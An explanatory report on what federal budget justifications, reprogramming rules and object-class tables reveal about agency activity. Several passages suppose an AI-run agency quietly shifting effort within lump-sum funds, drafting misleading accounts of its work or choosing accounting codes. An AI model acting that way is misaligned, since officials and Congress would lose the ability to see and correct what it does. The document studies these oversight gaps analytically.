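# What Federal Budget Justifications, Line Items and Reprogramming Notices Show About Agency Activity

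## How does Congress give an agency money, and what records does that leave?

The United States government may spend money only when Congress has provided it by law. This rule comes from Article I of the Constitution, and Congress applies it each year through twelve regular appropriations bills, which fund departments and agencies for a fiscal year running from October 1 to September 30. Agencies request the money in writing, Congress grants it by law, and officials then account for it in further documents, many of them public. These records are one of the few regular sources on what a federal agency does, but they exist to control money, so readers have to infer the agency's work from them.

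### Accounts, lump sums and lines

Congress provides money by appropriation account, which is usually one paragraph of an appropriations act. Most accounts are lump-sum appropriations, meaning that the law gives a single total for a broad purpose and does not divide it. *Public Law 119–74* (2026) funded the Census Bureau's current surveys this way for fiscal year 2026. Without naming any survey, the paragraph provides $318.5 million for the necessary expenses of "collecting, compiling, analyzing, preparing, and publishing statistics" and allows the bureau to use some of it for promotion and outreach.

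Accounts are divided into programs, projects or activities, or "lines" for short. Agencies propose lines in the books they send to Congress, and the appropriations committees list them in tables that accompany the act. The lines within an account can differ from one year to the next, according to *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations*, an overview for Congress's nonpartisan research staff (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023).

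Three legal limits apply to any appropriation:

- Purpose. An agency may spend the money only on the objects for which Congress appropriated it. It may buy things that Congress did not name if they are necessary to the stated purpose and no other appropriation covers them.
- Time. The Census Bureau had one year to commit its survey money. The next paragraph of the same act gives it $1.17 billion for periodic censuses, which it may commit until September 30, 2027.
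- Amount. The agency may not commit more than the total.

Within those limits, the agency normally decides how to divide a lump sum, and courts have largely left that choice alone. Congress can restrict the choice, as it did in the same 2026 act by requiring that $4.86 billion of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's operating money go to the purposes and amounts listed in the committees' tables. That requirement gives the tables the force of law for that account.

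An obligation is a commitment that binds the government to pay, such as a signed contract or salary an employee has earned. Congress gives the agency authority to commit money, the agency then incurs obligations, and the Treasury pays the bills, sometimes in a later year. Separate documents record each step.

### One year's money, from request to "actual"

*Reporting on Agency Budget Execution* (Fiorentino, 2022) follows the fiscal year 2020 salaries and expenses account of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Department of Labor, through the whole budget cycle. Fiorentino picked this account because it is simple, with no transfers in or out that year. The table lists the main documents in roughly the order they appear. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office.

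| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's budget request | Agency | OMB | Generally no |
| President's budget, including the Appendix | OMB, from agency drafts | Congress | Yes |
| Budget justification | Agency, with OMB clearance | Appropriations subcommittees | Yes |
| Appropriations act | Congress | Agency, OMB and Treasury | Yes |
| Explanatory statement | Appropriations committees | Congress and the agency | Yes |
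| Apportionment | OMB, at the agency's request | Agency | Yes, from fiscal year 2022 on |
| Appropriation warrant | Treasury | Agency | No, federal users only |
| Transfer and reprogramming notices | Agency | House and Senate Appropriations Committees | Mostly no; the Defense Department is the main exception |
| SF 133 budget execution report | OMB, from data agencies send to Treasury | President, OMB and Congress | Yes |
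| USAspending.gov account page | Treasury, from agency data | Congress and the public | Yes |
| Treasury statements of payments | Treasury | President, Congress and the public | Yes |
| "Actual" column of a later Appendix | OMB, from agency data | Congress | Yes, months after the year ends |

Work on a budget begins about eighteen months before the fiscal year starts. OMB's *Section 25—Summary of Requirements* (2025) set a September 8 deadline for agencies' first fiscal year 2027 submissions. Outsiders usually do not see these requests, so they cannot compare what an agency wanted with what the White House let it ask for.

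The public record of the bureau's 2020 money starts in March 2019, when the President asked Congress for $590 million, of which $550 million was for running the bureau and $40 million for moving its headquarters. The bureau also expected $99 million from a trust fund and from reimbursements, so it divided $689 million among its lines in its budget justification, the book in which an agency explains its request. Justifications are much more detailed than the President's own volumes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Agency Justification of the President's Budget* (2022). Since 2021 the law has required agencies to post them on USAspending.gov within two weeks of giving them to Congress.

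Congress does not have to follow the request. The act that the President signed on December 20, 2019, more than eleven weeks into the fiscal year, provided $587 million: $560 million for one year's general expenses and $27 million, available until the end of fiscal year 2024, for the move. The gap was much wider for fiscal year 2026, when the President asked for $648.0 million for the same bureau and Congress enacted $708.5 million, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), a summary by an association of social science organizations.

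The committees divided the $560 million among the bureau's lines in the explanatory statement, the text with tables that accompanies the act. The act itself did not divide the money. Such a statement generally is not legally binding, because it has not gone through both chambers and to the President as a bill must. Riccard and Fiorentino add that agencies may still treat it as binding, since ignoring the committees might have consequences in their next appropriation. In the statement for the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026*, the committees declare that the statement "indicates Congressional intent" and that agencies should also comply with the earlier House report, unless the statement addresses the point differently. In 2020 Congress also required the Bureau of Labor Statistics to submit an operating plan setting out any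 departures from the statement's table.

OMB then releases the account's money to the agency in a legally binding step called apportionment. It can apportion by quarter, by activity, or by both. OMB did not publish the 2020 apportionment for this account, but the 2022 one is public. It released $702.7 million in four quarterly amounts, with no footnotes and no division by program. OMB must now post each apportionment within two business days of approving it (Congressional Research Service, 2025). After the 2020 apportionment, Treasury issued a warrant on January 28, 2020, that recorded how much the bureau could draw on and under which law.

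During the year, the bureau had to give the two appropriations committees at least 15 days' notice before any transfer, and before any reprogramming that met criteria in the act. Fiorentino could establish from Treasury's internal list that no transfers took place. Reprogramming is harder to check because the notices are not public, so an outside reader has no direct way to know whether the bureau sent any.

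The SF 133, a standard report on each account's money, shows how much the bureau had available and how much it had obligated by year's end. In 2020 it had $660.6 million for general expenses, including the $560 million appropriation and $100.6 million in collections. It obligated all but about $515,000, which could not be used for new commitments after the year closed. It obligated none of the $27 million for the move. Because OMB had apportioned the account by quarter, the report lists the obligations under that heading and does not divide them by line.

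USAspending.gov does break obligations down by program activity, the level just below the account, and by object class, a code for the kind of thing bought. Its total for the bureau was $662.8 million, about $2.8 million above the SF 133 figure. Fiorentino lists timing differences, data quality problems and later accounting adjustments as possible reasons. In 2021, 19 of 58 agency inspectors general found errors of this kind when they compared their agencies' submissions to the website with the SF 133s. The bureau's discrepancy is under half a percent, too small to affect a reading of the whole account but possibly large enough to matter for a small program.

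Payments lag behind commitments. By the end of September 2020, Treasury had recorded net outlays of $466 million against the $560 million appropriation, and most of the remaining $94 million had been committed but not yet paid.

The last document in the sequence is the President's budget for a later year. For each account, its Appendix gives actual figures for the year that has ended, estimates for the current year and proposals for the next. In February 2020 the estimate for the bureau's 2020 obligations was $690 million. The actual figure, published on May 28, 2021, almost eight months after the fiscal year ended, was $660 million. The untouched moving money would account for most of the difference. The final figure for this account appeared more than two years after the first public request.

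### Four levels at which money can move

Plans change after Congress acts, and Riccard and Fiorentino sort the possible changes into four levels. Changes at each lower level leave less for an outsider to find.

The top level is a transfer from one agency's account to another agency's, and the next is a transfer between two accounts of the same agency. Both require specific authority in statute, and the agency must typically tell the appropriations committees beforehand. Treasury records the amount, the date, the legal authority and both accounts, but keeps the list on a site for federal users. Some transfers also appear in public apportionments. OpenOMB's *Salaries and Expenses*, a web copy of a fiscal year 2026 apportionment for a Labor Department account, includes a footnote explaining an expected transfer of $6,399,000 into the account.

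The third level is reprogramming between lines of one account. Here the default is reversed, and an agency may move the money unless a statute restricts it. Congress usually requires notice only above a certain amount or percentage, or when the agency would create or end a program. OMB also instructs agencies to get its clearance for reprogramming requests. The committees may therefore learn of a large shift before it happens, while the public does not. Agencies handle smaller shifts internally, often without telling Congress.

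At the lowest level, an agency has discretion over how it spends the money within a line. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has one line for productivity and technology and another for executive direction and staff services. Moving money from the second to the first would be reprogramming. If the bureau moved analysts from one productivity study to another, the line's total would not change, and the bureau normally would not have to send a notice.

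The boundary between the two lower levels is not always clear. Riccard and Fiorentino treat a shift between salaries and rent inside one line as ordinary discretion, but they also quote a definition from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that counts moving money from one object class to another as reprogramming. Whether such a shift needs a notice depends on the wording of the particular act. An agency with three broad lines can change far more of its work at the bottom level than an agency of the same size with thirty narrow ones.

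### Money planned, money committed and work done

The documents above cover money planned and money committed, but readers often want to know what work an agency did. The request, the justification, the act, the committees' tables and the apportionment all show planned money, meaning what someone proposed, allowed or released. The SF 133, the USAspending.gov pages and the "actual" column show money committed, and Treasury's statements show the payments made on those commitments. No entry in these accounts directly measures work done, such as surveys run, cases closed or inspections made. The Appendix and the justifications do include narrative passages about programs and their performance, but the agency writes them to support its request for money.

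An agency's work can change considerably while its funding barely moves. In its justification for fiscal year 2027, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists 2,019 full-time-equivalent staff and $704.0 million for fiscal year 2025, then 1,773 staff and about $708.5 million for fiscal year 2026. Staffing fell by 12 percent while funding rose slightly. The bureau's operations must have changed, but those totals don't show which statistics lost staff or what the bureau bought in their place.

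The reverse case is harder to detect. Effort, meaning the staff time, machine time and attention given to a task, can move to another task without changing any planned or committed amount. A statistician costs the same whichever survey she works on, and a computer the bureau already owns costs about the same whatever it processes.

People have always been able to redirect effort in this way, within the limits of what managers can order and staff will carry out. In an AI-run agency, AI systems would make or carry out most operating decisions while officials kept formal authority. Could such an agency switch to substantially different work within a lump-sum appropriation without having to notify Congress, and could anyone tell from its budget records?

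## What does a budget justification say an agency does?

An agency writes its budget justification to persuade two appropriations subcommittees to fund it, and to do that it has to describe its work line by line. Anyone who suspects that an agency has changed what it does can therefore start by comparing this year's justification with last year's. How much the comparison reveals depends on who decided what the justification must contain and how finely it divides the money.

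### What goes into the book

OMB sets requirements in Circular A-11, its manual for preparing and carrying out the budget. Separate sections cover the agency's September request to OMB, the Appendix to the President's budget, and the justification that goes to Congress. Agencies reuse much of the material across the three documents, but the rules for each differ.

The September request has the most demanding rules. OMB's *Basic Justification Materials* (2025) tells agencies to discuss the evidence for major proposals, "both positive and negative", and to compare the costs and benefits of adding or removing money at the margin. Agencies must also justify significant staffing changes against projected workload, and OMB may ask for unit costs and productivity trends. Outsiders would learn a great deal from this material, but agencies are not allowed to release it.

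OMB's *Budget Appendix and Print Materials* (2025) prescribes the contents of the public Appendix account by account. Each entry for an annually funded account opens with proposed appropriation language, the paragraph the President wants Congress to enact. In the fiscal year 2026 Appendix, published on GovInfo, the paragraph for White House salaries and expenses would provide $80 million. It would cap a few small items, such as travel at $100,000, and leave most of the money undivided. Agencies draft these paragraphs by marking up the last enacted version. In some years the Appendix prints the deletions struck through, so readers can see which restrictions an agency wants Congress to drop.

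The program and financing schedule comes next, listing the account's obligations by program activity and showing where the money comes from. Other schedules cover object classes and employment. Staffing appears in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is a year of full-time work by one person or several part-timers. OMB wants the narrative that follows to be "concise and factual", without hyperbole, and to include tables that match performance to dollars.

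OMB's *Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025) sets the rules for the justification book. The book must contain the agency's annual performance plan, or take the form of one, and must describe activities and proposals for each program, project and activity. Congress has added other items by statute, such as a report on old audit recommendations that the agency has not carried out and a list of reporting requirements that it considers outdated.

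The appropriations committees shape most of the remaining content. According to the Congressional Research Service, they often use the reports accompanying their bills to tell agencies how much detail to give on an account or to request specific information about a program. Justifications therefore vary in form by agency and subcommittee. Most explain how the request differs from the current year's level, often in a table, called a bridge, that lists each increase and decrease with a reason.

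### What OMB's clearance does to the text

Most agencies must send their budget justifications to OMB at least five working days before Congress gets them. The same rule covers testimony, letters to committees, written answers and press releases about the budget. In a memorandum to agencies, OMB (2001) was already calling clearance of communications with Congress "a long-standing policy".

OMB says it reviews budget justifications to ensure that they are consistent with the President's budget. Its instructions do not mention checking workload figures against the agency's records. Clearance therefore makes a justification a reliable guide to the administration's position, but adds little assurance that the agency has described its work accurately.

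Hearings only partly make up for this. Witnesses must give "frank and complete answers to all questions", but they may not reveal what the agency asked OMB for, and they should avoid volunteering opinions at odds with the President's request. By law, an official may send Congress a request for more money only if the House or Senate asks for one. A committee has to find out indirectly which work an agency would have expanded, given the choice.

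### Who decides the list of lines

Budget tables show only money that moves between line items, so the list of line items limits what any later comparison can reveal, however honest the narrative is.

Agencies need OMB's advance approval for the program activities they list in the Appendix schedule. OMB's *Summary of Requirements* (2025) sets October 1 as the deadline, about four months before the budget goes to Congress. The same date normally applies to creating, merging or renaming accounts. OMB asks for a "meaningful breakdown of the total program", and its guidance for the September request suggests that each line serve a single strategic objective where possible. Neither guideline sets a maximum size for a line. The committees can divide the account differently in their tables.

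A new list can also make old and new figures hard to compare. *Operation and Maintenance Programs (O-1), Revolving Funds (RF-1)* (2026), from the Pentagon (now officially the Department of War), shows the account for the Combat and Operational Medicine Program falling from $43.5 billion in fiscal year 2026 to a request of $23.5 billion for 2027. A new account for private-sector care appears directly below it with a request of $22.2 billion, so the department has almost certainly split the old account rather than planned to halve its medical spending. The two requests total $45.7 billion, slightly more than the 2026 figure.

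That split is easy to spot because both halves are on the same page, but a function that moves into an existing line is much harder to follow. The Army's "Examining" line, in the recruiting group, had $202.5 million in 2025 and $177.7 million in 2026, and has no request for 2027. The exhibit does not show whether the Army is ending the work or funding it elsewhere.

### Five lines at the International Trade Commission

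The US International Trade Commission (USITC) investigates whether imports injure American industries or infringe American patents. It also analyzes trade for Congress and the President and maintains the official tariff schedule. Congress funds it through the annual Commerce, Justice, Science appropriations act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade-Related Agencies*. It is one of the few executive agencies exempt from executive branch review, and OMB prints its figures without revising them, so its budget justification presents the Commission's own case for funding.

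USITC's *Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* requests a total of $134.0 million and divides it among five lines. The table gives obligations in millions of dollars.

| Line | 2025 actual | 2026 estimate | 2027 request | Change, 2026 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import injury investigations | 46.1 | 44.8 | 42.8 | −1.9 |
| Unfair import investigations | 44.2 | 38.2 | 41.5 | +3.3 |
| Industry and economic analysis | 27.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | +5.1 |
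| Tariff and trade information | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Trade policy support | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 | +1.9 |
| Total | 130.0 | 125.9 | 134.0 | +8.1 |

The Commission's argument is mainly about staff. It had 433 FTEs in fiscal year 2025, expects to afford 412 in 2026 on an appropriation of about $122 million, and wants 441 in 2027. Its bridge assigns $6.9 million of the $8.1 million increase to personnel and the rest to items such as contracts, travel and training. The bridge doesn't show which work the increase would fund, so a reader has to calculate that by subtracting one column from another in the line-by-line table.

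The import injury line would shrink by 4 percent, while industry and economic analysis would grow by 17 percent, the largest increase in dollars. But the Commission's narrative presents record numbers of import injury cases as a main reason for more money, so someone who read only the opening pages would probably expect the new money to go to those cases. The Commission has not hidden the shift, since the narrative also mentions rising demand for analysis.

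According to the narrative, the injury workload will "remain at record levels", but the Commission's table shows new cases falling from 91 in 2025 to 87 in 2026 and 70 in 2027. The numbers do support the more cautious phrase used elsewhere in the book, "historically high levels", since the annual average was 40 in fiscal years 2002 to 2011 and 53 in the following decade.

Other forecasts look more like planning assumptions than predictions. The Commission completed 120 requests for technical assistance in 2025 and estimates the same number for each of the next two years. It also expects 65 new unfair import cases in each of those years.

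The book is most informative about a change that no budget table isolates. Congress and the executive branch asked for fewer factfinding investigations in 2025, and the Commission started four, down from eleven in 2022. The Commission reports that the dip allowed it to "flex its resources" toward technical assistance and other areas with more work, and to build new economic models. This is the kind of shift in effort the previous section described. It was sensible, and outsiders know of it because the Commission chose to mention it.

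Two charts show staff hours per factfinding investigation and total hours of technical assistance from 2016 to 2025. These figures are much closer to a measure of effort than any dollar figure in the book. The corresponding charts for injury and unfair import work show the number of cases, not hours.

The book also reports staffing by office, with 398 people on board in late January 2026. According to a note to the staffing table, the Commission may let an office exceed its allocation temporarily, and may make the change permanent by shifting positions if the workload persists. The book lists "integration of artificial intelligence (AI)" among its technology plans for 2027, but neither the table by line nor the spending table has an entry for it, so the scale of the plan is unknown.

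### Three hundred lines at the Pentagon

The O-1 exhibit is much larger but consists almost entirely of tables, because the military services and defense agencies explain their requests in separate volumes. It covers operation and maintenance, which pays for training, fuel, repairs, bases and many civilian salaries. Thirteen accounts cover the active forces, reserves and National Guard, the fund for partners fighting Islamic State, and the main defense-wide account. Those accounts contain 300 lines with a request for fiscal year 2027. The totals include "mandatory" money, which the department hopes to receive outside the annual appropriations acts.

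| Fiscal year 2027 request | Trade Commission | O-1, thirteen accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $134.0 million | $382.1 billion |
| Number of lines | 5 | 300 |
| Average line | $26.8 million | $1.27 billion |
| Average line as share of total | 20% | 0.33% |
| Largest line | $42.8 million | $24.6 billion |
| Smallest line | $5.0 million | $288,000 |

In dollars, the Commission's lines are much smaller than the Pentagon's. The average line in the Pentagon's O-1 is more than nine times the Commission's entire request. But the average Pentagon line is a smaller share of total spending, because the Pentagon divides its money into sixty times as many lines. Those lines vary widely in size, and the eight that exceed $10 billion together hold 30 percent of the money.

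The exhibit is best at showing where the department plans to put its money, which readers can find without inside knowledge. Funding for Northern Command, which defends North America, would rise from $256 million in 2026 to $746 million in 2027, and funding for Southern Command, which covers Central and South America, would rise from $226 million to $465 million. In the account for fighting Islamic State, money for Iraq would fall from $213 million to $119 million, while Lebanon and Jordan would get their own lines for the first time in the years shown.

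The O-1 gives much less information about what the department does with the money. The Navy's $14.3 billion line for ship depot maintenance has a clear purpose, but the O-1 does not give the number of ships or the length of the repairs. Funding for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, rises from $3.0 billion to $16.3 billion in one year, with $12.4 billion of the request in mandatory money. The exhibit gives no reason for the increase. The Army requests $2.2 billion for "Other Service Support" and $384 million for "Additional Activities", labels that barely describe the spending. The O-1 also has no tables of FTEs or completed work to compare with the dollar amounts.

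Seven lines are titled "Classified Programs". Together they rise from $27.4 billion in 2026 to $30.7 billion in 2027, about 8 percent of the total, so an outsider can see that spending on classified work is growing but not what the work is. The defense-wide line, at $24.6 billion, is the largest in the thirteen accounts and about 183 times the size of the Trade Commission's request.

Even the past-year column can be misread. The Army's account shows $520 million for environmental restoration in 2025 and nothing for 2026 or 2027, although the Army has not stopped cleaning up its sites. The department requests that money in separate accounts, and it appears in the Army's account only after the transfer. The Pentagon also moves money among lines during the year, so the enacted figures for 2026 may not match what it finally spends.

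The Trade Commission's document is a better guide to activity than the O-1. The Commission's lines are broad relative to its budget, but the document reports case counts, staffing and some hours alongside the dollar amounts. The O-1 has many more lines, but most give only a title and a total.

### How far to trust the figures and the narrative

Figures for a year that has ended are the most reliable, because they come from accounting records. For the fiscal year 2027 budget, OMB locked nearly all past-year figures on November 5, the same day agencies lost the chance to revise their year-end reports to Treasury. Errors can remain, as inspectors general found when they checked spending data. Even an accurate figure shows only that the agency committed the money under a particular label, and the agency decided which work belonged under that label.

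Past-year workload counts can be equally reliable when outsiders take part in the work. Companies and their lawyers file the trade cases that the Commission counts, so they could easily challenge a false total. Staff hours are harder for outsiders to check because the records are internal.

Current-year estimates and requests are plans, and actual results can differ from them, as they did from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate for 2020. Readers can test an agency's forecasts by comparing its old justifications with later results. The U.S. International Trade Commission, for example, posts its justifications back to fiscal year 2006. If an agency has overstated its caseload year after year, readers have reason to expect that its next estimate will also be too high.

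The narrative should be read with the most caution, because no auditor signs it and the agency chooses the comparisons. For instance, the Commission warns of vacancy rates as high as 20 percent in offices with statutory duties. In its staffing table, the tariff office has the 20 percent gap, with 12 people for 15 planned positions. Those 15 come from the hiring plan for fiscal year 2027, so they include some positions that the Commission is asking Congress to fund. The shortage may well be real, but the percentage makes it sound worse than three unfilled positions.

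Someone who relies on budget justifications could reply that misleading appropriators is risky for an agency. The same subcommittees return every year, question officials in public and control the next appropriation, and a knowingly false statement to Congress can be a crime. This is a good reason to believe specific claims about the past, such as a staffing total or a case count, because an agency has little to gain from inventing a figure that its own employees could expose.

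The deterrent is much weaker for predictions, emphasis and omissions. The Commission forecast a record workload a few pages away from a table that contradicts the forecast, and nobody would call that a punishable falsehood. The Commission could also have left out its remark about flexing resources without making any figure in the book less accurate.

An honest budget justification also doesn't bind the agency later. The Commission counted its staff in January 2026, eight months before the start of the fiscal year covered by its request. It could describe its plans truthfully and then reassign staff in response to new cases. Any penalty for lying also depends on officials knowing what their agency does. In an AI-run agency, officials could send Congress a mistaken description in good faith because they relied on an account of the work drafted by the AI systems.

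## What do object-class tables reveal about staff, contracts and machines?

Object-class tables sort an agency's spending by the kind of thing bought. They come from accounting codes, while the narrative in the budget justification is written by the agency. If an agency replaced much of its staff with AI systems, these tables would probably show the change more clearly than any other part of the budget. They are far less useful for finding out what the staff or the systems were working on.

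Federal law requires the President's budget to present obligations by object class for every account. OMB prints these figures in the budget's Appendix and totals them in a separate volume. The Federal Spending Transparency page *Element*, part of the data standard behind USAspending.gov, refers to OMB's definitions of object classes, so figures on that site should follow the same definitions.

### Five classes and thirty-four codes

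OMB's *Object Class Analysis* for fiscal year 2027 covers the whole government. It focuses on direct obligations, which agencies finance from appropriations, and divides them into five major classes. The amounts are for fiscal year 2025.

- Personnel compensation and benefits: $656.3 billion, for civilian and military pay and benefits, including some benefits for former personnel.
- Contractual services and supplies: $945.5 billion, for everything from travel and rent to research contracts and fuel.
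- Acquisition of assets: $289.0 billion, for equipment, land, buildings and loans.
- Grants and fixed charges: $7.1 trillion, mostly grants, benefit payments and interest.
- Other: $335.9 billion, nearly all of it "financial transfers".

Grants, benefits and interest make up about three quarters of the direct total, so an agency's overall spending can be a poor guide to how it operates. The Social Security Administration, for example, spent $8.1 billion on its own staff in 2025, less than half of one percent of its obligations.

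OMB divides the five classes into 34 codes. Each code describes what an agency buys, "regardless of the purpose, function, or program served". In an example from an older edition of the rules, OMB's *Section 83 -- Object Classification (MAX Schedule O)* (1999), an agency records a federal employee's wages for constructing a building as personnel compensation, but records the price of a finished building as acquisition of assets. By the same logic, an economist and a safety inspector with permanent full-time jobs share one code, whatever they work on.

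Six object-class codes matter most for tracking a switch from people to machines. The table's descriptions follow the 1999 rules, and its figures are direct obligations in millions of dollars from the fiscal year 2027 volume.

| Code | What it covers | 2025 actual | 2026 estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 Full-time permanent | Regular salaries and paid leave, but not overtime or benefits | 229,319 | 203,272 | −11.4% |
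| 25.1 Advisory and assistance services | Management support, studies, engineering and technical advice | 72,203 | 73,476 | +1.8% |
| 25.2 Other services from non-federal sources | Contract services that fit no other code | 310,188 | 325,597 | +5.0% |
| 25.3 Other goods and services from federal sources | Purchases from other agencies or accounts that fit no other code | 121,317 | 128,891 | +6.2% |
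| 25.7 Operation and maintenance of equipment | Running, repairing and storing equipment under contract, including computer systems | 67,088 | 76,124 | +13.5% |
| 31.0 Equipment | Durable goods such as vehicles, furniture, computers and weapons, and most software | 205,059 | 239,876 | +17.0% |

Codes 25.2 and 25.3 are catch-all categories defined mainly by what they exclude, so a reader can infer very little about what an agency bought from a large increase in either. The examples for 25.2 in the 1999 rules include financial audits, typing services and college tuition for employees. Together the two codes accounted for $431.5 billion in 2025, or 46 percent of all contractual services and supplies.

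The Pentagon accounted for 92 percent of federal equipment purchases in 2025 and 85 percent of equipment operation and maintenance, so the government-wide totals mostly reflect military hardware. Detecting a rise in civilian computing requires figures for individual agencies, and even there the equipment code combines servers with trucks and desks.

### Where an AI purchase would appear

None of the 34 codes has "artificial intelligence", "software" or "cloud" in its title, so none isolates AI. Computing was already spread across several codes in 1999, depending on how the agency obtained it:

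| How the agency obtains the system | Code in the 1999 rules |
|---|---|
| Permanent employees build or run it | 11.1 |
| The agency leases hardware or software | 23.3 Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges |
| Consultants supply software as an integral part of their contract | 25.1 |
| A contractor does basic or applied research | 25.5 Research and development contracts |
| The agency uses a contractor's machines through time-sharing or data-center outsourcing | 25.7 |
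| The agency buys hardware or software, or pays a company to develop software | 31.0 |

These rules predate modern cloud services, so they aren't enough to determine how an agency should code a cloud service or AI subscription today. By analogy, a software subscription would go in 23.3 because it looks most like a lease. Paying a company each time the agency uses an AI model on the company's computers looks more like time-sharing, which would go in 25.7. But OMB has revised the list since 1999, for instance by adding a code for military housing allowances, and it may have revised the computing rules too. OMB's *Summary of Changes* (2025) lists no amendment to section 83 in that year's circular, but the rules could have changed in any of the many earlier years.

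A separate code for AI would also be hard to define. An agency might pay a consultant for a report that an AI system helped write, or buy accounting software with a built-in chatbot. Under the 1999 rules, the report would probably count as an advisory service and the software as equipment. The agency would have no obvious way to decide how much of either price to count as AI spending.

Each code mixes different kinds of spending, so it is hard to tell from a total what an agency bought. Code 23.3 also covers postage and electricity, and 25.7 also covers vehicle repairs. An agency's 25.7 spending could double because it moved its work to a contractor's AI systems or because its aging trucks needed more repairs.

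Changing the form of a contract can also move money between codes without any change in the work. Under the 1999 rules, if an agency switched from buying software licenses to renting the same software, its equipment spending would fall and its spending on "communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges" would rise. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the agency was buying fewer computers and using more phone service.

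The published figures come from agencies' ledgers. The Treasury Department's *USSGL Crosswalk* (2026), a guide to fiscal year 2027 reporting, matches lines of the object-class schedule with ledger accounts and codes, such as code 1110 for the first personnel line. A miscoded purchase can therefore reach the public table unless someone catches it, and in an AI-run agency, an AI system might choose the code.

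### Is the government replacing employees with contractors?

Permanent salaries fall by $26.0 billion between 2025 and 2026 in the government-wide figures, while other services from non-federal sources rise by $15.4 billion. The figures for individual agencies do not support reading this as a shift of work from federal employees to contractors.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 72 percent of the fall in salaries, but its total spending on people barely changes:

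| VA, millions of dollars | 2025 actual | 2026 estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent salaries (11.1) | 63,142 | 44,276 | −18,866 |
| Other staff and extra pay (11.3 and 11.5) | 1,785 | 7,729 | +5,944 |
| Civilian benefits (12.1) | 6,700 | 19,896 | +13,196 |
| Benefits for former personnel (13.0) | 3 | 12 | +9 |
| All personnel compensation and benefits | 71,630 | 71,913 | +283 |

VA probably recorded a large part of its 2025 benefits and extra pay as permanent salaries. A year earlier, it had expected to spend $47.0 billion on permanent salaries and $19.7 billion on civilian benefits in 2025, much closer to the 2026 pattern. Excluding VA, permanent salaries across the government fall from $166.2 billion to $159.0 billion, a decline of 4.3 percent instead of 11.4 percent.

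The increase in contracts is just as uneven. Spending under code 25.2 at the Department of Homeland Security jumps from $7.2 billion to $59.0 billion, then drops to $22.8 billion in the 2027 request. All other agencies together spend $36.3 billion less under this code in 2026 than in 2025. VA's coding may again explain part of that decline, because its spending on supplies rises from $2.0 billion to $25.7 billion while its spending on other services falls by $15.2 billion.

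The Homeland Security figure is also an estimate. Congress had not enacted the department's 2026 appropriation when OMB prepared the budget, so OMB used the annualized level of the last stopgap law wherever it would normally use the regular appropriation. OMB also warns that the 2026 and 2027 estimates may not reflect all the management actions under way in agencies. Those actions could include staff cuts.

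Checking a single code against the total for its major class helps separate real changes from coding changes. Salaries fall sharply at both VA and the Department of Education, but total personnel costs fall sharply only at Education. Permanent salaries there drop from $537 million to $382 million, benefits from $205 million to $135 million, and all personnel costs from $799 million to $560 million. Contractual services and supplies rise slightly, from $4.59 billion to $4.65 billion. For every dollar of personnel costs, the department would spend $8.30 on contracts and supplies, up from $5.75.

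The Department of Education also spent $1.17 billion on operating and maintaining equipment in 2025, more than twice what it paid in permanent salaries. It spent less than $500,000 on buying equipment, which suggests that it relies heavily on machines that contractors own, although the figures don't show what those machines do. They also don't show whether, when staff left, the department stopped some of its work, handed work to contractors, or had the remaining employees do more.

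### Work for other agencies

An agency's page in the object-class volume breaks down only its direct obligations by object class. Reimbursable obligations, which the agency finances from payments it receives for goods and services, appear as a single line. For the whole government, that line totaled $667,982 million in 2025.

Suppose one agency pays another to run its computer systems. The buyer might record the payment under object class 25.3. The seller records its costs, perhaps for staff or equipment, as reimbursable, and its page combines all reimbursable obligations in a single line. Elsewhere in the volume, OMB splits reimbursable obligations by object class, but only for all agencies combined. That split shows $73.2 billion of permanent salaries in 2025, about a quarter of the government's total, but not which agencies paid them.

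For some agencies, the undivided line covers nearly everything. In 2025, $86.8 billion of the Postal Service's $88.6 billion in obligations was reimbursable. Its page shows only $217 million for personnel, which is clearly not the full cost of the staff who deliver the mail.

The same costs can also move between direct and reimbursable obligations from one year's tables to the next. In OMB's *Object Class Analysis* for fiscal year 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had no direct personnel costs in any of the three years shown. In the volume published a year later, it had $1.67 billion of them for 2025, and its reimbursable obligations for that year had fallen from an estimated $3.06 billion to an actual $49 million. Its payroll had almost certainly been included in the single line for reimbursable obligations before.

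Under the 1999 rules, nearly all spending from a revolving fund, which charges its customers and uses the income to keep operating, counts as reimbursable. If a department ran its AI systems from such a fund and charged its bureaus for using them, the department's page would not separate the cost of the machines from the cost of the people who maintained them.

### The $195 billion that changed labels

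Two categories changed much more between the two volumes. In the fiscal year 2026 volume, OMB estimated that agencies would spend $314.0 billion in 2025 on benefits for former personnel and $104.8 billion on financial transfers. The actual figures, reported a year later, were $118.5 billion for benefits and $335.8 billion for transfers.

Almost all of the drop in benefits comes from Other Defense–Civil Programs, a group of accounts that includes military retirement, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the civil service retirement system.

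| Fiscal year 2025, millions of dollars | Estimate | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits for former personnel, all agencies | 313,972 | 118,529 | −195,443 |
| Other Defense–Civil Programs | 260,166 | 93,781 | −166,385 |
| OPM | 50,328 | 21,452 | −28,876 |
| Financial transfers, all agencies | 104,814 | 335,766 | +230,952 |
| Other Defense–Civil Programs | 2,341 | 169,018 | +166,677 |
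| OPM | 0 | 51,632 | +51,632 |

In Other Defense–Civil Programs, the fall in one code matches the rise in the other to within $300 million. The group's total direct obligations also barely changed, from an estimated $262.9 billion to an actual $263.2 billion. OPM shows a similar pattern, except that some of the money came from a third code. Its civilian personnel benefits fell from an estimated $24.5 billion to an actual $27 million.

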